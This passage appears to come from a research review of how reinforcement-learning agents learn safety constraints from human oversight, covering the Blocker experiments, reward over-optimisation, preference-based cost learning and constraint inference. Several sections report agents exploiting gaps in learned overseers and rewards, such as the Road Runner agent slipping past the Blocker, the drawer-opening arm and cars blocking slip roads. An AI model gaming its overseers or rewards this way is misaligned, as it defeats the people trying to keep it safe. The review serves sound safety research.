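In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. A person checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the game. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person from a record of these decisions, and permanently takes over the blocking.

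Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. The researchers chose dangers that the agent can still avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours per game, at reduced speed. The Blocker then ran for 12 to 24 hours at full speed, with a threshold set low to favor blocking harmless actions over missing dangerous ones.

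In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker has to stay in place permanently, though. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were never blocked, and these agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting, because once an agent avoids a danger, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

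Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on. An early Blocker closed the usual version of this loophole, and deaths stayed low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not prevent this, presumably because that position was unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

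The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. The retrained Blocker still allowed one death every 10,000 frames, or 100 in a million.

The repair took little work, but the failure appeared only after 16 million frames, and an experiment that stopped at 10 million would have looked like a success. The agent's deaths also had no serious consequences, so the researchers could let it die thousands of times before they looked into the problem.

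### What a rare danger costs

Saunders and colleagues worked out what the overseer's time would come to on other problems. The total time $C$ is the time per label, $t$, multiplied by the number of observations the person has to label. Most of those observations are harmless. If one observation in $\rho$ is a catastrophe and the Blocker needs $N_{\text{cat}}$ examples of catastrophes, the person has to sit through $\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$ observations, so

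$$C = t\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The overseer therefore needed $0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was that low only because a new agent constantly makes mistakes. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, to teach a simple rule about how low a paddle may go. Overseeing a competent agent therefore takes much more human time than overseeing a clumsy one, which is a problem because people want to use competent agents.

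Some dangers also come late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

The formula has a single ratio, but most real tasks have many dangers, and the rarest one determines how long the overseer must keep watching. Suppose a task has one danger that appears once in 166 observations and another that appears once in 100,000, and the Blocker needs 120 examples of each. By the time the overseer has seen the rare danger 120 times, the common one has appeared about 72,000 times.

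The 110-day figure assumes a procedure in which the person looks at every observation and waits for dangers to occur at their natural rate. A better procedure could reduce it.

### Places that nobody has labelled

In a small enough world, the overseer can use a table of forbidden actions instead of a classifier. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier paper that Saunders and colleagues built on, describes a program that keeps such a table. Once the agent has tried each catastrophic action, the table is complete and the human can leave. In a world of images, the same state rarely recurs, so a classifier has to replace the table, and it must recognise every catastrophic action, including those that no person has labelled.

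The number of unlabelled states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. If each of $n$ variables can take $k$ values, there are $k^n$ combinations, or cells. With ten values each, three variables give a thousand cells and ten variables give ten billion. The Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium receives 60 numbers on the Goal task, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than a billion billion cells. The guarantee that Chirra and colleagues proved for their segment labels requires a label in every cell.

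If this argument were literally true, the Pong Blocker could not have learned its rule from 120 catastrophes, since its input was an image made up of 25,200 numbers. It could do so because the danger depended on little more than the height of the paddle. If a danger depends on only $m$ of the $n$ variables, $k^m$ cells matter instead of $k^n$. For two variables with ten values each, that is a hundred cells. The learner must also find which two variables matter, but 60 variables form only 1,770 pairs, so the search is manageable. The learner would need a label in every cell only if the danger had no pattern.

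The argument holds only when the classifier lacks the data to learn which variables are irrelevant. For that, it needs examples in which an irrelevant variable changes and the danger stays the same. In Road Runner, the danger is being caught by the Coyote, wherever on the screen that happens, but the Blocker apparently had too few examples from the top of the screen to learn that position is irrelevant.

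Oversight can keep such examples out of the data. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left, near the first of three barriers. When the overseer blocked it from shooting that barrier, the agent learned to stay to the barrier's left, where it received no penalties, and for many games it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have had to label for 70 hours to collect the missing examples. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right, which worked because they knew where the missing examples were.

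### Why a small average error can be dangerous

Suppose labels are plentiful and the delivery robot from the route example now has a hundred shortcuts. Each shortcut has a reward of 10 and a true cost of 1. The long route still has a reward of 6 and no cost, and the budget is still 0.2. The learned cost is correct for 99 of the shortcuts and 0 for the other. If the labelled trips are spread evenly over the shortcuts, the average error is 0.01, which looks excellent.

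The robot would use shortcuts on 20% of its trips if its cost model were perfect, but with the learned model it always takes the one shortcut whose cost the model gets wrong. The model assigns that shortcut a cost of 0, so the multiplier falls to zero and stays there, while the true cost is 1, five times the budget. The model's average error on these trips is 1, a hundred times its average error on the labelled trips.

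The example also shows why size matters. Suppose each shortcut has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged in this way. A robot with one shortcut has a 1% chance of finding an error to exploit. With a hundred shortcuts the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is close to certain, although the expected average error is the same in all three cases. Real errors are not independent, since similar shortcuts tend to share them, so the risk grows more slowly. But it still grows, because a larger problem gives the policy more options and one bad estimate is enough for it to exploit.

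*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, traces the problem to a change in distribution, since people label the old policy's behaviour and the optimised policy behaves differently.

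More labels of the old behaviour may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. They assume that no setting of the reward model matches human judgement everywhere, so training favours accuracy on whatever the old policy did often. In their smallest demonstration, a tiny network learned a bumpy reward over two-dimensional actions. The network was accurate around the initial policy, but as training moved the policy away, the true reward rose for a while and then fell. The argument does not apply to a network that could fit human judgement exactly, though such a network would still need examples of the new behaviour.

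### Over-optimisation in recent systems

Researchers call this rise and fall over-optimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a policy trained against a fixed learned reward almost always improves on that reward, but its true performance improves only at first and then often declines. Larger reward models and more data can reduce the effect, which supports the optimists' case because model size and data both tend to grow with the problem. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates over-optimisation with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

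*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) bears more directly on safety, because harm rose along with true performance. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether the robot has followed its instruction. Training raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. When the researchers instead trained the arm on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose at least as much and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. They then ran the policies on a real arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before either kind of training, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

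Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure is higher because in most failures the arm makes no progress, and those are easy to recognise.

The mathematics of gentle optimisation explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Suppose training rewards a high score $r$ but penalises the policy for moving away from where it started, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies the old probability of each run by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all runs. Successes scored 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all runs 0.32, so both outcomes were bound to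 spread. Robometer supplies a reward, not a cost, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent in a constrained problem, which trains on reward minus a weighted learned cost. An unsafe shortcut will spread if its score after subtracting that cost is still above average.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that anyone can run before training, by labeling a few hundred runs of the initial policy and checking whether the bad outcome scores higher than the runs it competes with. The test was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction beforehand. They also found a repair: put the other objects back where they started, render the images again and score those. Both depend on someone having thought of wrong drawers as a kind of failure, so the test can't detect a danger that nobody has listed.

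### What people have tried

Saunders and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce the amount of human labelling, and later work has tried some of them. One is to ask the person only when it matters. Chirra and colleagues did this with a novelty rule, which beat the other ways of choosing queries that they tried. But each result averaged only three training runs, and they scored the rule by how well the agents did. They did not measure whether it met the stricter condition that Saunders and colleagues had set for avoiding every catastrophe, which is that the rule for calling the overseer must never miss a new danger.

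Another proposal is to seek out danger early, which lowers $\rho$. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this in five simulated control tasks in *Look Before You Leap* (2021). They sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent wouldn't learn to stay away while the overseer was still collecting examples. At about 0.1 seconds per label, oversight took around three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker. The approach works, at least when the experimenter knows where the obstacle is, but an experimenter who doesn't know what the danger looks like can't start the agent beside it.

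The same experiments exposed a weakness in the 2017 method. In one task, a puck had to reach a target without touching a barrier. When the puck could stop instantly, a Blocker that judged only the next action was good enough. When the puck could slow by only 0.002 per step from a top speed of 0.025, it needed about a dozen steps to stop, and the Blocker intervened too late. Xu and colleagues had their system look ahead using a learned simulator, which brought catastrophes in the puck tasks close to zero.

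A learned simulator can also supply the dangerous examples, which is how ReQueST avoids part of the labour problem. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes a method for recordings that contain no accidents. It runs the policy inside the simulator and uses an estimated cost to label the predicted states as violations or not. The examples require no human time, but they are only as good as that estimate and the simulator.

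An obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Li and colleagues saved part of their 20,000 queries for policy training, and their agent did worse without those late labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of people. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest outputs and retrained the reward model. Over-optimisation shrank, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried. The best variant kept all the old labels and restarted the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier damage.

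Relabelling has another drawback for safety because the correction comes after the harm. If ten of a robot's thousand shortcuts are rated safer than they are, it may take all ten, one at a time, with a correction after each one. This only wastes time in a simulator, but a real robot could do harm each time.

Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the old ones, so that examples resembling the current policy's behaviour count for more. On a summarising task with a small language model, their method raised the share of summaries judged better than a reference from 63% to 74%. However, much of the gain seems to have come from another change, which was to measure how far the policy had moved from the previous round instead of from its starting point. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the share from 60% to 67.5%, while the full method reached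 72%.

It is also possible to limit how far the policy moves in the first place. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much protection this gives. Take a learned or hand-written reward $\hat R$ whose correlation with the true reward $R$ is $\kappa$ on the behaviour of some trusted starting policy $\pi_0$. They proved that for a new policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

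The $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\pi_0$, and $\chi^2$ measures how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the old one. With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that raises the share of one shortcut from 1% to 2% has to improve the learned reward by about 0.04 standard deviations before the formula guarantees an improvement in the true reward. A policy that takes that shortcut every time has to improve the learned reward by 4.3 standard deviations.

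In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, which normally goes with short journeys. The cars learned to block the slip roads so that the motorway ran freely, and the true score fell from −2.3 to −57 (in thousands). When the researchers limited how far the policy could move from the old one, the score instead rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 achieved by training on the true reward. In a simulation of insulin dosing, limiting the change in the states that the patient reached also improved results, but keeping each dose close to the old policy's did not, because small differences in dose added up to very different blood sugar levels.

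Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that gentler optimisation only slowed the spread of wrong-drawer failures. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the average true reward. That average can rise while one kind of harm becomes more common, unless the true reward penalises that harm heavily enough. On the drawer task, the success rate rose even as wrong-drawer failures spread.

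Staying close to the starting policy also limits how much the new policy can improve. In a simulated pandemic, the best policy limited in this way scored −10.2, a little better than the starting policy's −12.3 but far below the −2.7 achieved by training on the true reward. The approach also needs a starting policy that is already reasonably safe, such as ordinary human driving. A robot that learns from scratch begins with random movements, and staying close to those doesn't make it safe.

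## Whether human labels are enough to pin down a constraint

The dispute so far has mostly been about how many labels a method needs and where they come from. But an agent could learn the wrong constraint even if labels were free, unlimited and always correct, because several constraints can fit the same labels. A constraint is identifiable if the data rule out every alternative that would make the agent behave differently.

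### The right order and the wrong average

Suppose a policy produces four trajectories equally often, with true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 97. The mean is 25, so the policy breaks a budget of 20. A cost model that assigns 0, 1, 2 and 30 keeps the four in the right order and the same three below 20, so it agrees with every possible comparison and every safe/unsafe label. But the mean under this model is 8.25, so the policy appears to be well within budget. Any learned cost between 20 and 77 for the worst trajectory would fit the labels and still put the policy within budget.

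An agent trained on the learned cost will run the worst trajectory as often as that cost allows. If the agent can change how often this trajectory occurs while the other three stay equally common, the limit is 65% of the time under the learned cost and just under 20% under the true cost. At 65%, the true expected cost is about 64, more than three times the budget.

In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of cost differences from how often people disagree, since a small difference should produce more split decisions than a large one. This doesn't help with the worst trajectory. If its cost is 30, then under this model people would wrongly prefer it to the trajectory costing 2 about once in 1.4 trillion comparisons. If its cost is 97, they would do so even less often, so no dataset could show whether the cost is 30 or 97.

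Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, identify the same problem in language models. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements equal weight. Real datasets also tend to include each pair of answers only once, making it impossible to measure how often people prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons between answers can always find the model its developer would like best.

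### Giving the learned cost a longer tail

Li and colleagues developed preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), which tries to correct the estimated safety costs without asking people how large they are. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model compresses the heavy tail of very high-cost runs, and PbCRL restores some of it. When Li and colleagues scored 5,000 trajectories from the Goal task, the true mean cost was above the budget, but the ordinary model's mean was below it.

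PbCRL sets the budget at zero on the learned scale, so an unsafe trajectory should have a learned cost above zero. The ordinary model trains on unsafe trajectories by minimising $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. PbCRL changes this to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big),$$

where $\delta>0$ is the width of a "dead zone" above the budget. Training now pushes unsafe trajectories beyond $\delta$ and not merely beyond zero. For a trajectory with a learned cost of 1, the ordinary loss pushes upwards with a strength of 0.27. With $\delta=1$, the strength is 0.5.

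Li and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost, which makes the distribution's tail heavier. The proof doesn't show that the tail has the right weight. An unsafe label is the same whether the true cost is 21 or 97, so labels alone can't determine how large the correction should be. On Goal, a $\delta$ of 0.1 did little, 1 worked best, and 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues judged these settings against the true cost, which nobody would have in a real application.

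A further term in the loss rewards the model for spreading its costs out:

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{\mathcal H(p(\mu))}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, and the denominator is the entropy of the comparison labels, which measures how mixed they are. Li and colleagues call this a signal-to-noise ratio. Training can't change the labels, so in practice the term rewards variance. It is meant to help the policy learn, because a cost model that gives every trajectory nearly the same cost provides little guidance on what to change. On Goal, the term cut the true cost halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4, but it barely changed the final cost. With ten times the weight on the term, the return fell to 6.5.

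Training has two stages. The cost model first learns from 18,000 queries about recorded trajectories, and the second stage uses the remaining 2,000 queries to label what the policy does as it trains. During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ by comparing the share of trajectories that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that the overseer marks unsafe. In the four-trajectory example, both shares are one in four, so PbCRL would make no correction even though the learned mean is about a third of the true one.

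The table gives the average true cost in Safety-Gymnasium, with the return in brackets.

| Task (budget) | Trained on the true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | Ordinary Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.82 (2,619) | 4.66 (2,367) | 3.26 (2,084) | 5.58 (2,494) |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.88 (3,057) | 4.62 (2,659) | 3.66 (2,415) | 4.91 (2,807) |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 (5,876) | 4.85 (5,247) | 4.05 (4,816) | 5.89 (5,948) |
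| Goal (20) | 20.70 (23.5) | 18.50 (23.4) | 8.20 (5.8) | 26.97 (24.3) |
| Push (35) | 36.17 (4.8) | 34.86 (3.2) | 20.05 (1.1) | 41.85 (4.1) |
| Button (40) | 38.25 (9.0) | 37.51 (8.7) | 4.26 (−2.0) | 50.78 (9.0) |

PbCRL is the only method in the table that met the budget on all six tasks and still had a reasonable return. But on Walker2d, where the ordinary model was already within budget, PbCRL's correction only lowered the return. On Push, its return was a third lower than that of the agent with the true cost. RLSF made the opposite mistake to the ordinary model and overestimated the cost. On Goal, its learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, so it held the agent back from safe actions.

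The labels were simulated and, as Li and colleagues assume, free of noise, so labelling mistakes can't explain why the ordinary model went over budget. The recordings came from an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which elsewhere in the paper trains on the true cost. If it did so here too, the recordings probably included plenty of behaviour close to the budget, where labels are most informative, and this would have helped every method that used them.

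The method also worked in two simulated driving tasks, getting past a blocked road and changing lanes. With a budget of 0.1, its costs were 0.07 and 0.08, while the ordinary model went over budget on both. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on a public set of human comparisons. With another language model as judge, PbCRL had win rates of 82.1% for harmlessness and 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. Nobody knows the true cost of a harmful answer, so this test can't show whether PbCRL estimated it correctly.

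### Asking people for the amount

In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost of a run is mostly a count of its unsafe steps, so labelling every step, as Chirra and colleagues did on Goal, would distinguish a cost of 30 from a cost of 97. But counting treats every unsafe step as equally bad. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, point out that a car should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches, but not with the same priority.

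In their method, a person sorts recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and then says roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. If $\bar r(\tau)$ is the average reward per step of a trajectory, the probability that someone prefers $\tau_i$ to the worse $\tau_j$ becomes

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_i)-m}+e^{\beta\bar r(\tau_j)}}.$$

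The margin $m$ counts against the better trajectory, so the model has to score the two trajectories further apart to fit the same choice. The algorithm tries different margins until the gaps between the groups' average rewards match what the person said.

The test used a simulated point that moves towards a goal past two forbidden regions, with penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method correctly found both regions but understated how much worse one of them was. Its estimates improved considerably when it was given margins in which the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad, but that ratio came from the true rewards, not from a person's judgement. The method also started with the task reward and a list of four features that might matter, two of which were the forbidden regions.

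Knowing the correct differences in cost between trajectories is not enough to determine the budget. In the four-trajectory example, the trajectory with a cost of 2 is labeled safe and the one with a cost of 97 is labeled unsafe. These labels are consistent with a budget of either 20 or 30, but a policy with a mean cost of 25 exceeds only the lower budget. To distinguish between the two, someone has to label trajectories with costs between 20 and 30.

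People may be able to quantify their judgements more reliably than researchers have feared. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 prices. The labellers reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Training on prices should help a model predict them, but the size of the improvement suggests that the answers weren't mostly noise. However, nobody paid real money, and deciding what a better answer is worth may be easier than deciding how many near misses are as bad as one collision.

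### Learning from people who obey the constraint

People can also convey a constraint by obeying it while the agent watches. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion is sitting on it, and the simulator where the agent trains doesn't include the lion. An expert who takes the upper bridge shows that something must be wrong with the lower one.

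The method must be given the reward, because without it we couldn't tell that the expert took a detour. It assumes that the expert never takes a forbidden trajectory and takes each permitted one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$, so higher-reward trajectories are more common. It then searches for the set of forbidden states and actions that makes the demonstrations most probable.

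The delivery robot's short route has a reward of 10 and its long route a reward of 6. With $\beta = 1$, an expert permitted to use both would take the long one only 1.8% of the time. Ten long trips in a row would then be nearly impossible, so if an expert makes them, the short route is almost certainly forbidden.

Suppose there is also a third route, which is safe but has a reward of only 2. With the short route forbidden, the expert takes the long route 98.2% of the time. Forbidding the third route as well would raise this to 100% and so explain the demonstrations slightly better. The constraints that make the demonstrations most probable therefore forbid everything the expert didn't do. To avoid this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours the smallest set of constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes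 the same ambiguity and remedy, and adds that finding the smallest set exactly is intractable.

The remedy can miss real dangers. An expert may have no reason to go near some dangerous places, and a learner that prefers few constraints will assume that those places are safe. An agent with a different task might then go there.

Anwar and colleagues avoid the problem of amounts by allowing no violations at all. If the limit is zero, it doesn't matter whether a run's violations add up to 30 or 97. In their main tests, simulated robots learned from demonstrations not to run backwards past a line. The constraint learned with Ant, a four-legged robot, also worked for an Ant with two disabled legs and for a Point robot with a different task. For Point, the researchers had to relearn the constraint from position alone, since the rest of Ant's data described its body. Two rival methods also kept these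 robots behind the line, but they forbade so much else that the robots earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint.

Examples of bad behaviour help a method locate a constraint much more accurately. Papadimitriou and Brown gave their method 100 good and 100 bad recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot that had to stay short of a line 8 units away. The method placed the line within about 0.3 units of its true position. Another method, which learned from 200 supposedly good recordings, some of which broke the constraint, was off by more than 8 units and put the line near the robot's starting point.

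Examples of unsafe behaviour can be dangerous to collect, so Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. They train a model of the robot's movements on these demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't take these trajectories, the method treats them as evidence of where the constraint lies. In simulated control tasks, it led to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. The method relies on the expert being close to optimal, so if the expert takes a longer route out of habit, it could infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

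Its main version also relies on knowing the reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that Safe RLHF and learning constraints from demonstrations both require someone to separate the task from safety in advance. When people say which of two runs they prefer, they may be weighing the task and safety together.

### Ambiguity that only another environment removes

If all the feedback comes from one environment, more of it may be useless, whatever kind it is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the same argument applies to costs of that form.

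Suppose the delivery robot learns in a yard where all the traffic is on gravel and there is no gravel anywhere else. One cost model assigns a cost of 1 to each metre in traffic, and another assigns 1 to each metre on gravel. Both give the same cost to every trajectory that is possible in the yard, so no label, comparison or demonstration collected there can distinguish them. At a second site with a quiet gravel path and a busy paved road, a single comparison between the path and the road is enough to distinguish the two models.

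Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along a trajectory and $w$ the weights. A comparison gives only the sign of $w\cdot(\Phi(\tau_1)-\Phi(\tau_2))$. In the yard, any two trajectories differ by the same amount in traffic as in gravel, so every difference is a multiple of $(1,1)$. The true weights are $(1,0)$. Adding $(-1,1)$, which is at right angles to $(1,1)$, gives the false weights $(0,1)$ and changes none of the answers. The proof generalises this example. If another environment allows a difference that is not a linear combination of differences in the first, some false weights fit unlimited feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both.

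Larian and colleagues used this in an algorithm that first picks the environments that would rule out the most false weights, then picks questions within them. In small grid worlds, the resulting rewards led to perfect behaviour on layouts the learner had never seen, and to almost perfect behaviour on a version with lava. Spreading the same number of questions at random over the environments left errors in both.

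The best kind of feedback depended on how much there was. With unlimited data, comparisons narrow down the weights more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. With only five queries, stops narrowed them down least and demonstrations most, because each demonstration shows that the expert's choice beats many alternatives. But when the queries were random in the lava world, stops beat comparisons, because stops tended to occur right before the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

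The algorithm that chose the questions had access to the true reward and the full list of features. Someone who could write those down would have little need to learn the constraint from people. The experiments therefore show that between 4 and 12 well-chosen environments can be enough on average, but they don't show how to choose them without that information.

### When a harmless feature accompanies danger

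Gravel in the yard is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with danger in the training data but doesn't cause it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how such features affect a learned reward. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient or scratches an itch. For each task, a program supplied 52,326 comparisons based on the true reward.

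The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them did badly. The reaching arm succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. For feeding the figures were 60% and 99%, and for scratching 1% and 97%. In each task, the learned reward gave its own agent a higher score than it gave the agent trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm had optimized the learned reward as intended.

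The reaching arm spun very fast. In the training data, high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the agent pushed speed far beyond anything in the recordings. The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned that moving further in that direction was better.

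Each additional input is another chance for a misleading pattern. Suppose an overseer labels ten trajectories. A yes/no feature unrelated to danger has about a one in a thousand chance of matching all ten labels. With 60 such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 6%, and with 10,000 a match is nearly certain. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, performance improved drastically. The arm's performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs they left in.

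More labels quickly get rid of coincidences like these. With 30 labelled trajectories instead of ten, even 10,000 irrelevant features would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of producing a match. Patterns that come from the data collection are harder to remove. A thousand more recordings of a spoon approaching from the front wouldn't show what happens behind the head. The number of comparisons can also exaggerate the variety in the data, since 324 trajectories can form exactly 52,326 pairs.

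Removing inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the robot needs. An input that looks unnecessary may also matter. When the learned reward had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same limited inputs but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

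Later work has found similar problems in language models, where the spurious feature is often the length of an answer. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give some reason for optimism in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, some relevant to its quality and some spurious, and prove that a learner can then recover the relevant ones from the data. It is unclear whether real danger fits these assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also tries to make reward models rely less on length and style.

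*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, which are pairs that a person considers equally good, and picks those expected to most reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. In the robot's case, a tie between a quiet gravel path and a quiet paved one would show that gravel itself doesn't make a path worse. The yard has no quiet gravel path, though, so someone would have to build one, simulate one or go to the other site.

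An agent can develop this kind of confusion even when it is trained on the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must collect a coin that is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

### Constraints that labels can settle

Optimists can avoid the problem of averages by choosing a different constraint, such as a rule that at most one run in five may be unsafe. The labels in the four-trajectory example show that one run in four is unsafe, so the policy fails whether the worst run has a cost of 30 or 97. Rules that forbid something outright also avoid the problem. But under either kind of rule, a run with a cost of 21 counts as much as one with a cost of 97, which is a poor way to judge a self-driving car. For constraints where severity matters,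 optimists still have to show that people can judge how dangerous a run is, and a ratio that a program calculated from the true reward doesn't show that.

The sceptics' difficulty is that size alone doesn't cause these ambiguities. The four-trajectory example would be the same in a grid world, and a larger world is more likely to contain a quiet gravel path. Their better argument is that the usual test can't detect the problem. Researchers check a cost model on held-out labels, which normally come from the same environment and the same kind of question as the training labels. A model that penalises gravel instead of traffic would get all of them right. In a small simulator, researchers can then compare the resulting agent's behaviour with the true cost, but there is no true cost for the problems these methods are meant to solve.

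## How mistakes and disagreement among overseers distort a constraint

The proof behind RLSF assumed correct labels, and the tests of PbCRL used labels without noise. Real overseers make mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes matters more than their number. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong key, tend to cancel out over many labels. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a systematic error, such as marking every icy patch "safe" because the camera can't show ice. Overseers may also apply different standards, become more lenient as they tire, or press the stop button a moment too late.

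### Random flips

Suppose a careful overseer would call run A safer than run B with probability $p$, and a random slip reverses the answer at rate $e$. The record shows "A" if the overseer meant A and didn't slip, or meant B and did. The probability of that is

$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=(1-2e)p+e.$$

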